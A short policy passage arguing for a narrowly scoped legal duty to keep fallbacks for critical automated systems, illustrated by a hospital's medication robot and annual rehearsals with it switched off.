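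The best argument for a legal duty to keep a fallback is that the hospital saves the €60,000 while patients bear much of the loss when the robot stops. A manager who compares only the hospital's own costs will therefore keep too few fallbacks. But this doesn't justify a duty for every machine. Shelby would require little for systems that are unimportant and easy to replace, and regular rehearsals for important ones that have a fallback. A similar law could apply only where a short interruption would seriously harm people, and let each organisation choose its own fallback. It could require the hospital to prepare one day's urgent doses each year with the robot switched off.
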